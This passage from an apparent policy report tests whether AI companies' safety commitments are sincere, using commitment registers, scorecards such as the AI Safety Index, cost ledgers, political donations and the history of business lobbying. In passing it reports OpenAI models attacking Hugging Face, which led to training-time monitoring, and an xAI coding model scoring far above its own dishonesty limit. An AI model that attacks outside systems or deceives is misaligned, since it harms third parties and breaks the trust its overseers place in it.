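Descriptions of current practice are harder to classify. Anthropic introduces a list of its risk assessment methods by saying "we may employ the following techniques", which leaves it free to use none of them. AI Lab Watch, a project that monitored AI companies' safety practices, advised companies to explain their plans for various situations but to distinguish those plans from binding commitments. If a company doesn't make that distinction, it is fairest to record the statement as a description and not count a later change as a broken promise.

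AI Lab Watch also defended promises that depend on other companies. If a precaution is costly and does little good when only one company takes it, a company can promise to take it once it is assured that its rivals will too. This is reasonable, but the entry should record what assurance would be enough, because otherwise the company could do nothing indefinitely without breaking its promise.

### Catching silent edits

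A company can change a web page without telling anyone, so each entry needs a copy of the page and the date it was saved. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a record in an archive of AI policy documents, is a good model. It gives the date of the copy its summary is based on, September 22, 2024, and refers readers to the official source for the current text.

In early 2025, weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, Anthropic removed its Biden-era commitments from its website without notice. All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* reports that the deleted text included pledges to share information about AI risks with industry and government, and to research bias and discrimination. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, spotted the deletion. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company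 still intended to honor the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

The self-serving explanation is that Anthropic wanted less visible association with Biden, and with research on bias in particular, once Trump was in office. More innocently, somebody may have tidied up a page that referred to a former administration's program. The deletion broke no promise, since the company had pledged to do the work but hadn't pledged to publicize it. Its later conduct is better evidence of whether it kept the pledge. In the July 2026 version of the page, Anthropic (2026) describes testing by American and British government institutes and research on discriminatory outputs, so by its own account it kept working in both areas. That counts against the idea that it had abandoned the work, but it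 doesn't explain the edit, since a company that cared about the work but feared the political association could also have deleted the text.

Dates on companies' own pages can mislead. In an archived copy marked "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", Anthropic (2024) lists the White House commitments fourth among eight sets of promises. But the copy also mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, so someone edited the page after that date in November. The copy could show the page before the reference to the commitments was deleted or after Anthropic restored it.

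The July 2026 version differs from that copy in other ways. In the older text, Anthropic says that by default it doesn't train its generative models on users' prompts or outputs. In the newer one, customers "can choose to opt-out of model training". Anthropic also describes a ban on using Claude for "activities related to political campaigns or elections" in the older text, and for "disruptive and deceptive activities related to elections" in the newer one. Both changes loosen a restriction, but Anthropic may have announced them elsewhere, so a register keeper has to look for an announcement before calling an edit silent.

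Anthropic deserves some credit for making such comparisons possible. When it opened the page, it listed 72 promises made over the previous 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. Wang and colleagues held the page up as an example for other companies because it matched each promise to the actions meant to fulfill it. The page now links to half-yearly archives, but Anthropic selects these itself, and they might miss an edit made and reversed within six months, so outsiders need their own copies.

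### Scoring the White House commitments

With a register in hand, an outsider can start checking delivery. Wang and colleagues did this for all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The signatories had made eight commitments:

1. Test models internally and with outside experts who try to make them misbehave, a practice called red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
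3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
5. Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publicly report models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.
7. Research risks to society.
8. Apply AI to major social problems.

The researchers broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text, and collected what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. One disagreement in four is a lot for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attribute much of it to the vagueness of the commitments.

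The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%. Because the September group still had more than 15 months to act, the researchers suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices. If so, part of the score measures what companies would have done without promising anything.

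Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this, 17% and 22.9%, because it scores the defense contractor Palantir at 0% in the text and 100% in the detailed results. The text counts eleven companies at zero. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, averaging 34.4%, with eight at zero. They scored highest on marking AI-generated content, at 92.2%, but many received full credit because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%.

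A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required public reporting, and a company might reasonably keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Scores can also overstate delivery, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety organizations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

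The researchers also didn't accept companies' claims of compliance without checking them. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information shared beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but got no credit because it didn't specify that they covered its AI systems. To prevent such disputes, the researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion, fit each company's business, and require public progress reports, perhaps six months after signing.

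### The AI Safety Index

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than whether companies keep their promises. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for systems that might escape human control), governance, and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index in July. The grades draw on public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies, with evidence up to June 3, 2026.

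Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, against absolute standards and with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged across the six areas. On its scale, an A+ counts as 4.3 and an F as 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Returned the survey | White House study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | 80.0% |
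| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | 76.7% (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | 66.7% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | Did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | Did not sign |

The five companies that returned the survey also hold the top five places in the ranking. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators and gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer. The ranking doesn't show how much each of these explains the result. The institute concedes that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

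Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises the objection that the institute behind the panel has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share its concerns. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Their shared concern probably lowers every grade, especially on existential safety, where the best grade was D+. That alone wouldn't change the order of the companies. But two indicators reward agreement with the panel's outlook, one for leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and another for companies that endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. A company can earn credit on the first through its leaders' statements alone. Individual reviewers' grades are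 confidential, so outsiders can't check how much a few severe graders affected the result.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, arguing that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair complaint about at least one indicator, which measures whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company has little power to do that once it has released the weights. But Mistral also failed on safety frameworks and governance, and a company that releases open weights can still publish a risk policy and protect whistleblowers. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have also released open-weight models, scored higher.

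Grade changes between editions also need careful interpretation. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but the institute had added a new reviewer and indicators on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall by that much with no change in its conduct. The written findings can be more useful than the grade. For example, the reviewers complained that four leading companies had weakened or voided promises to pause.

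### What became of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to score because they had a deadline. At the May 2024 summit, 16 companies promised to adopt safety frameworks by February 10, 2025, that set risk thresholds and say what they will do when a model crosses one. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least one component of the promise. That is a demanding standard, since a company with a nearly complete framework would fail it along with a company that had published nothing.

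METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) allows a more lenient check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by December 2025. Ten were among the 16 original signatories, so more than half of the signatories had delivered something. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. The six signatories missing from the count were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Some of these may have stopped competing to build the most advanced models, which would be an innocent reason to see no need for a framework. Mistral and Z.ai have less of an excuse, and the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish one in July 2026.

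The public change log for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the government added new companies as signatories on February 7, 2025, three days before the original deadline. Anyone scoring these companies needs to record their joining dates separately.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months late, and contained the rule on dishonest models. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%, well over the limit of 50%. The company said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Perhaps its authors had only chatbots in mind, but then they should have written that into the rule, and Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a bigger danger with models that act on their own.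 Gallagher's article presents findings by the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight, but in this case the number and the rule are both xAI's.

Google's possible breach was publishing a report late. On February 12, 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety checks. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since its release. If so, Google may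 well have done the tests on time, but the public had only the previous model's results for seven days.

### What the scores leave out

These scores all measure what companies disclosed or delivered, but many of the promises were easy to keep. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since developers want customers to know what their products can do. All 16 also got credit for joining a forum on safety standards, because each belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Sincere and opportunistic companies are about equally likely to keep promises like these, so keeping them has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

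When a promise is easy to keep, breaking it is stronger evidence about a company's sincerity than keeping it. Suppose 95% of sincere companies and 80% of opportunistic ones would publish a safety framework on time. Publishing on time then has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, so an observer who gave the company a 30% chance of being sincere would raise that only to 34%. Missing the deadline has a ratio of 5/20, or 0.25, and would lower the same observer's estimate to about 10%. These percentages are invented, but xAI's placeholders are stronger evidence about its sincerity than an on-time framework would have been about any other company's.

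Promises that are expensive to keep are often the hardest to score. Protecting model weights against a capable thief takes money and slows down researchers, so a company that did it well without outside scrutiny would show a good deal about its priorities. But the company would also have a sound security reason to publish few details, so a scorer who relied on public documents might give it a zero.

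## Working out what a position costs and earns

A register records what a company promised and whether it delivered. To judge whether an opportunistic company would also have delivered, outsiders need to estimate the position's net cost with a ledger of what it costs and earns the company. Few entries will be precise, but even a rough range can show whether the company gave up an hour's revenue or a year's.

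### The entries

| Side | Entry | Public evidence | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lost sales | Revenue from similar products the company does sell | Forgetting that some buyers will choose another of its products |
| Cost | Delay | Revenue growth after earlier releases | Counting all revenue during the delay as lost |
| Cost | Computing power | The company's own estimates, cloud prices | Applying an overhead to computing it doesn't cover |
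| Cost | Staff time | Names on safety reports, advertised salaries | Including work that also improves the product |
| Cost | Lost contracts | Procurement records, court filings | Using a contract's ceiling as its expected value |
| Cost | Legal exposure | Risk disclosures, fines, settlements | Treating every disclosed risk as likely |
| Cost | Government hostility | Dated orders, bans and investigations | Blaming one position for a dispute about another |
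| Gain | Reputation | Customer surveys, sales compared with rivals' | Crediting safety with sales that a better model won |
| Gain | Recruitment | Hires from rivals, departures, pay | Ignoring the appeal of valuable shares |
| Gain | Investor appeal | Prospectuses, share price after an announcement | Assuming that every investor likes caution |
| Gain | Influence over rules | The company's proposals compared with the final law | Assuming that agreement proves influence |
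| Gain | Harm to rivals | Each company's compliance cost as a share of its revenue | Overlooking exemptions |

Delay is the cost people most often exaggerate. Anthropic told investors that its run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A run rate is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so this one equals $1.25 billion a week. But if Anthropic held back a new model for a week, customers would keep paying for the old one. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, a week's delay would cost at most $125 million in revenue. The loss in profit would be smaller, because serving customers costs money and some of them would buy a week later.

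Companies sometimes publish how much computing power a safety measure uses. In August 2026 OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its models during training and evaluation. Liu reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If that activity costs $500 million a year, monitoring adds about $100 million. The 20% applies only to the monitored activity, not to everything OpenAI spends on computing. The cost of staff time usually has to be guessed. If 40 people each spend three months on a safety report, and each costs the company $1 million a year, the report costs $10 million.

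An outsider then has to subtract whatever the company would have spent anyway. OpenAI introduced its monitoring after its models attacked Hugging Face. A company that cared only about profit would also have bought some monitoring then, since a second attack could bring lawsuits and frighten customers, so only the spending beyond that amount counts as a cost of OpenAI's safety position. The best guide to this baseline is usually what the company did before it took the position, or what similar companies do without taking it.

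The cost of government hostility is harder to estimate. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic put no figure on this, and the warning is one of many that fill about 94 pages. Lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over an omission. The warning is therefore decent evidence that the risk exists but poor evidence of its size. A ledger can record the cost as unknown, but shouldn't count it as zero.

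Some items could count as either a cost or a benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance investors' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, and that a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. Anthropic had to disclose those limits on shareholders' power, but it may also have expected them to appeal to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic downplays its willingness to accept real costs for safety in the rest of the document. If he is right, Anthropic believed that some investors would see caution as a reason to pay less for the shares.

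### How supporting regulation can pay

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided that the rule raises its competitors' costs enough. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, model a market with one dominant company and many small ones. When production becomes more expensive for the small companies, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If it keeps its output the same,

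price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + d / (s × (1 − m))]

Here m is the dominant company's market share, d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%, and s is the percentage by which the small companies expand when the price rises 1%. Suppose m is 60%, d is 0.5 and s is 2. The denominator is 1.625, so a safety rule that adds $1 to the small companies' cost per unit raises the price by about 62 cents. The dominant company profits if the rule adds less than 62 cents to its own cost per unit. If buyers would readily go without the product, d is large, the price barely moves and the strategy fails.

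Salop and Scheffman compare raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. They note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

Many AI safety rules would impose fixed costs, such as an annual audit, that don't grow with the number of customers. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that early models of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs. Fixed costs can also keep small companies out of a market. A $10 million audit would equal 20% of revenue for a startup with $50 million in sales, but only about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue run rate.

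This is the mechanism behind the charge of regulatory capture, which is that companies get the government to regulate for their benefit at the public's expense. In September 2026, some members of Congress accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to shut out competitors, according to Earle (2026) in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the paper: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." That is true of some regulations, so whether the charge fits a particular company depends on which ones it supports.

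A self-serving rule still has to win votes. When Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government, he was surprised to find that people in the affected industries sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because they close the legal competition. In a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough on its own to get a rule passed.

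Anthropic makes the moral argument for AI safety rules and could also profit from them, so safety researchers aren't the only Baptists, and large developers aren't simply bootleggers. Yandle saw something similar in the debate over the Kyoto climate agreement, where he found bootleggers in "Baptist costumes". Opponents of AI regulation have a moral argument too. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry says 50 different state regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. Investors can sincerely worry about China and also make more money under lighter rules.

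### Testing a proposed rule

One test is whether the rule exempts small companies. Anthropic (2026) said that its policies were not an attempt to hold back smaller developers, and that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. Such an exemption removes most of the advantage in Salop and Scheffman's basic model, because the small companies' costs don't rise. Some advantage remains, because a startup would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor. Salop and Scheffman also show that a rule that burdens every existing company equally can increase the whole industry's profits if new companies can't easily enter and customers have few alternatives.

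It also helps to ask whether the rule would constrain its proposer first. A company that already does everything the rule requires will spend little to comply, while its competitors may have to catch up. But a sincere company would also already be taking the precautions it recommends, so this pattern doesn't distinguish sincere companies from opportunistic ones. Support for a rule that could stop the company's own next product is better evidence of sincerity. In July Anthropic (2026) called for civil penalties and for governments to have a way to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. That power would affect developers of the most capable models first, including Anthropic.

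How much supporting a government power to block AI releases could cost Anthropic depends on the threshold for using it. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic was quietly promoting a bill under which the government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. If officials could almost never show that, Anthropic would get credit for supporting a power that would rarely be used against it. Lansing suspects that Anthropic wants to keep regulation in its own hands, but she also quotes its warning to investors that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". A company that expected to gain from those rules could still have included the warning as a legal precaution, so it is only weak evidence against her suspicion.

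A rule can also protect the current leaders from new competitors. Yandle's warning signs include exemptions for existing producers, stricter limits for new ones and requirements to use a particular technology. In 1977 Congress required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, including plants that burned cleaner coal. Producers of dirtier eastern coal and most environmental groups celebrated. An AI law would raise the same suspicion if it required licenses for new models but exempted those already on sale, or required a testing method that only one developer owned.

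Of Anthropic's policy proposals, those on China best fit this description. The company wants tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Both measures would hold back Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would also protect Anthropic's product from imitators. Anthropic gives national security reasons for the proposals. Those reasons may be sincere, but Anthropic's support is weak evidence of its motives because the proposals also serve its business.

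An outsider can test whether a company supports a rule for commercial advantage by looking for a different rule that serves the moral purpose equally well without that advantage. Yandle observed that bootleggers wanted limits on Sunday alcohol sales but would not have supported limits on Sunday drinking. An outsider could ask a company that favors compulsory audits whether it would accept public funding for smaller companies' audits, or a standard that rivals could meet by cheaper methods. If the company refuses without a safety reason, a commercial motive becomes more likely.

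Another clue is that a company changes its moral argument but keeps making the same request. *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018) draws on its author's work under several administrations and concludes that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically between them. If a company sought an exemption in the name of safety in 2023 and the same exemption in the name of beating China in 2025, it probably cared more about the exemption than about either goal.

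### Rules that serve both the sponsor and the public

A rule can be good even if it enriches its sponsor. Yandle describes how protections for the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging and drove up lumber prices. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which owned its own forests, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, up 81% from a year earlier, but its gains did not make the owls any less protected. Yandle also cites the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that regulators have to balance competing demands, so they give no single interest group everything it wants and serve at least part of the public interest.

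Salop and Scheffman also conclude that consumers can benefit from a strategy that harms rivals, despite a higher price, if it makes the product worth more to them. A hospital, for example, might gladly pay more for an AI model that independent experts had tested. Any gain a company makes from harming rivals reduces its net cost of supporting a rule, so its support is weaker evidence of sincerity.

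### Political spending in the 2026 elections

Political donations are easier to price than most entries because the amounts are usually public. Two networks led the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

The donations went to two kinds of organization. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Public First Action, which the New York Post mistakenly called a super PAC, is a nonprofit with three affiliated super PACs. The nonprofit can campaign for policies and doesn't have to name its donors, but elections can't be its primary activity.

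| Giver | Recipient | Amount | Whose money | Usable in elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | The company's | No |
| Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1 million | His own | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million | An investor's | Yes |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | An investor's | Yes |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among Leading the Future's biggest donors.

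FEC filings confirm Amodei's gift, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), published in July. The evidence for the company's $40 million is mainly its own statements. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) covered the second half of the money but relied on Anthropic's statement, so it is not an independent check. Anthropic was also far from Public First Action's only backer. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

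Leading the Future has announced much more money than its filings show. In April it claimed to have raised $125 million, but it and its affiliates had disclosed only $50 million, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. By July the filings showed $75 million. The difference could be pledges that donors hadn't yet paid, or money in groups that don't report to the FEC. Until donors pay the rest, only the disclosed amount should count as a cost to them.

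Combined totals can also hide who paid and for what. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million in an open effort to elect candidates who would advance their preferred policies. It names Anthropic among the donors, although Anthropic barred its money from being used to elect anyone. Anthropic also has a political action committee, but its funds come from capped personal contributions by employees, not from the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

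Anthropic's two donations total $40 million, about 0.06% of a $65 billion run rate, or between five and six hours of revenue. Profit is a stricter measure. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies a quarterly profit of roughly $1.8 billion. The donations are about 2% of that. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford them whether it was sincere or merely hoped for favorable laws.

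Gifts from individuals should be compared with their personal wealth, which is harder to find than a company's revenue. If Amodei owned 1% of a company worth $1 trillion, for example, his $1 million would be 0.01% of that stake. Leading the Future's best-known donors are individuals, so it is misleading to compare its $75 million with OpenAI's revenue, which was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The $75 million would be about 0.3% of a full year's revenue at that rate. Personal money is also weaker evidence of a company's position, because nobody else at the company had to approve it. It isn't disinterested either, since an executive with shares profits when the company does.

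**The restriction on Anthropic's money.** Anthropic's February announcement was vague about elections, and Bloomberg, The Washington Post and other outlets assumed that its money would help pay for campaigns. According to Transformer, Anthropic disclosed that it had restricted the money's use in elections only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic may have imposed the restriction to obey that law and seen no need to advertise it, or it may have been happy for politicians to think it was funding campaigns. Transformer argues that the confusion probably helped Public First look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future.

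Anthropic's money may also have indirectly helped Public First Action's election work. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a nonprofit like this one to spend less than half its money on political activity, so each dollar it spends on public education lets it spend almost a dollar from other donors on elections. It is also not always clear what counts as political activity. The group ran an ad telling voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", which might not count because it asked them to call him but didn't ask them to vote for him.

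A position on AI safety can make a company political enemies. Anthropic's priorities in February included opposing federal preemption of state AI laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. That set it against an administration that was trying to override those laws. It later told investors that its political contributions and advocacy could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The Pentagon dispute was about military use of Claude, so it shouldn't be counted as a cost of opposing preemption.

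When Anthropic donated another $20 million in July, it knew much more about how the administration treated companies it disliked. That makes the second donation better evidence of sincerity than the first, but the potential gain had also grown, because the public was turning against AI and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Suppose an observer thinks that 60% of sincere companies in that position would have given again, and 40% of opportunistic ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 30% estimate of sincerity to about 39%.

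Both networks, Leading the Future and Public First, concentrated on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent supporter of regulation without electing an opponent of it. Other legislators may still have taken its spending as a warning that they could lose an election for writing an AI law.

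After that race, the industry became more careful. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan adds that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

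A super PAC network can improve its record by choosing safe candidates. White's *Election results* found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs achieved their goal in 80 (91%) of the 88 seats where they spent money on the primaries. Only 72% of the dollars were spent on the winning side. The AI networks were also less dominant than headlines suggested. They spent $79 million on congressional races, about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending counted in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

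An outsider would expect donors who wanted grateful allies in Congress to withdraw from close races and back candidates in safe seats, as Leading the Future did. Donors who sincerely feared that state laws would give China the lead might have kept fighting for close seats, though they might also have withdrawn if their support was hurting their own candidates. In October Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He gave up very little by saying so then, since AI money had become unpopular and Brockman had made the biggest OpenAI-linked donations.

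## Comparing positions before and after a political change

An outsider who can't estimate what a company gains from a position can sometimes watch what the company does when the gain disappears. Within months, an election can make the same statement much more harmful to the company without making the stated reasons for it any better or worse. A company that keeps its position probably wasn't holding it only for the political reward. If it drops the position, opportunism becomes more likely, though the company may have changed its mind.

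Political scientists have argued over this kind of comparison when studying whether American businesses wanted the welfare state. They had an advantage over anyone studying AI companies because they could eventually read the private minutes.

### Induced preferences

A company has an induced preference for a policy when the policy is the best option that seems politically possible, not the one the company would choose freely. Hacker and Pierson (2002) warn in *Business Power and Social Policy* that researchers who overlook this distinction will mistake business's weakness for influence.

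Suppose an AI developer wants no rules, would accept voluntary testing, dislikes compulsory testing and dislikes licensing even more. If legislators are choosing between compulsory testing and licensing, the developer will support compulsory testing, and its lobbyists can truthfully say that they back the testing bill. An outsider who sees only that choice will count the developer as a supporter of regulation. Once legislators rule out licensing, the developer has no reason to keep supporting compulsory testing.

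Sincere companies have induced preferences too. A developer that wants licensing may campaign for a voluntary testing bill because nothing stronger can pass. Supporting that bill doesn't make the developer opportunistic, but outsiders would be wrong to assume it wanted nothing more.

Hacker and Pierson use the Social Security Act of 1935 as their example. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who advised the government on the bill, thought that only about 5% of employers favored anything like it. In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), told some prominent employers that nearly all of a group of business advisers thought they should oppose unemployment insurance, yet "their disposition is to support something which they themselves don't believe in." He added that he wouldn't want anyone to repeat this. In public, business representatives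 often endorsed the idea of social security, then attacked the details and asked for delay. Edwin Witte, the bill's chief architect, thought they were trying to defeat most of the bill.

Business opposition to Social Security later faded. In a 1939 Fortune survey of executives, only 17.3% wanted to repeal it and 24.3% wanted to keep it as it was, while most wanted to modify it. But that doesn't show executives had wanted the law in 1935. They may have given up on repeal, softened the law while officials were implementing it, or changed their minds. Some of the companies it hurt most may also have closed. An AI company that accepts a safety law three years after it passes may likewise have fought it at the time.

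### What business groups said about Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, became law in July 1965. *The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman 2012) uses internal papers and public testimony to trace what the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce said about it before and after the November 1964 election.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Position |
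|---|---|---|---|
| May 1963 | NAM benefits committee | Itself, in private minutes | The issue "cannot logically be discussed on the merits" |
| January 1964 | US Chamber | Congress | "We do not need social security medicine" |
| September 1964 | NAM | Its field staff | Get businesses to press House members to oppose any such program |
| Late November 1964 | NAM | Executives, in a private meeting | Only two members of the key House committee are sure to oppose Medicare |
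| February 1965 | NAM | Its members | Keep writing to the House to stop Medicare |
| February 1965 | A NAM benefits supervisor | Representative John Byrnes, by letter | His alternative could be "strongly supported by industry" |
| May 1965 | US Chamber | Congress | Some retired people do have trouble paying, so raise their cash benefits |

The election had made some version of Medicare almost certain. The House now had 69 first-term Democrats, and the party's majority on the Ways and Means Committee, which controlled the bill, grew from 15–10 to 17–8. Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican, later compared the program to a truck already on the road, "all gassed up and going." His alternative was a voluntary federal insurance plan that would also cover doctors' visits.

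Leslie Dikovics, who spoke for the Council of State Chambers of Commerce, made the sharpest individual reversal. In January 1964 he told Congress that a "substantial portion of the aged are already covered." In May 1965 he endorsed "full and complete medical care" for old people who couldn't reasonably pay for it, and asked Congress to raise cash benefits under an existing program. A historian who read only the later testimony could easily conclude that his organization supported government help.

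Broockman reads the late support as strategic. It began just after the election, when nothing had made medical care for the elderly cheaper for employers. The NAM's minutes also record a tactical reason for it. By backing Byrnes, members could "at least" argue for separate financing if Medicare was inevitable. The letter to Byrnes lists five advantages of his plan, all of them over President Lyndon Johnson's bill and none over having no program. Broockman argues that preferring one program to another doesn't necessarily mean the NAM wanted either.

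He cites the November minutes for the NAM's decision to back Byrnes's plan, but by his own timeline, Byrnes proposed tax credits for private insurance that fall and didn't propose federal insurance until the following spring. The executives may have been discussing an earlier version of the plan.

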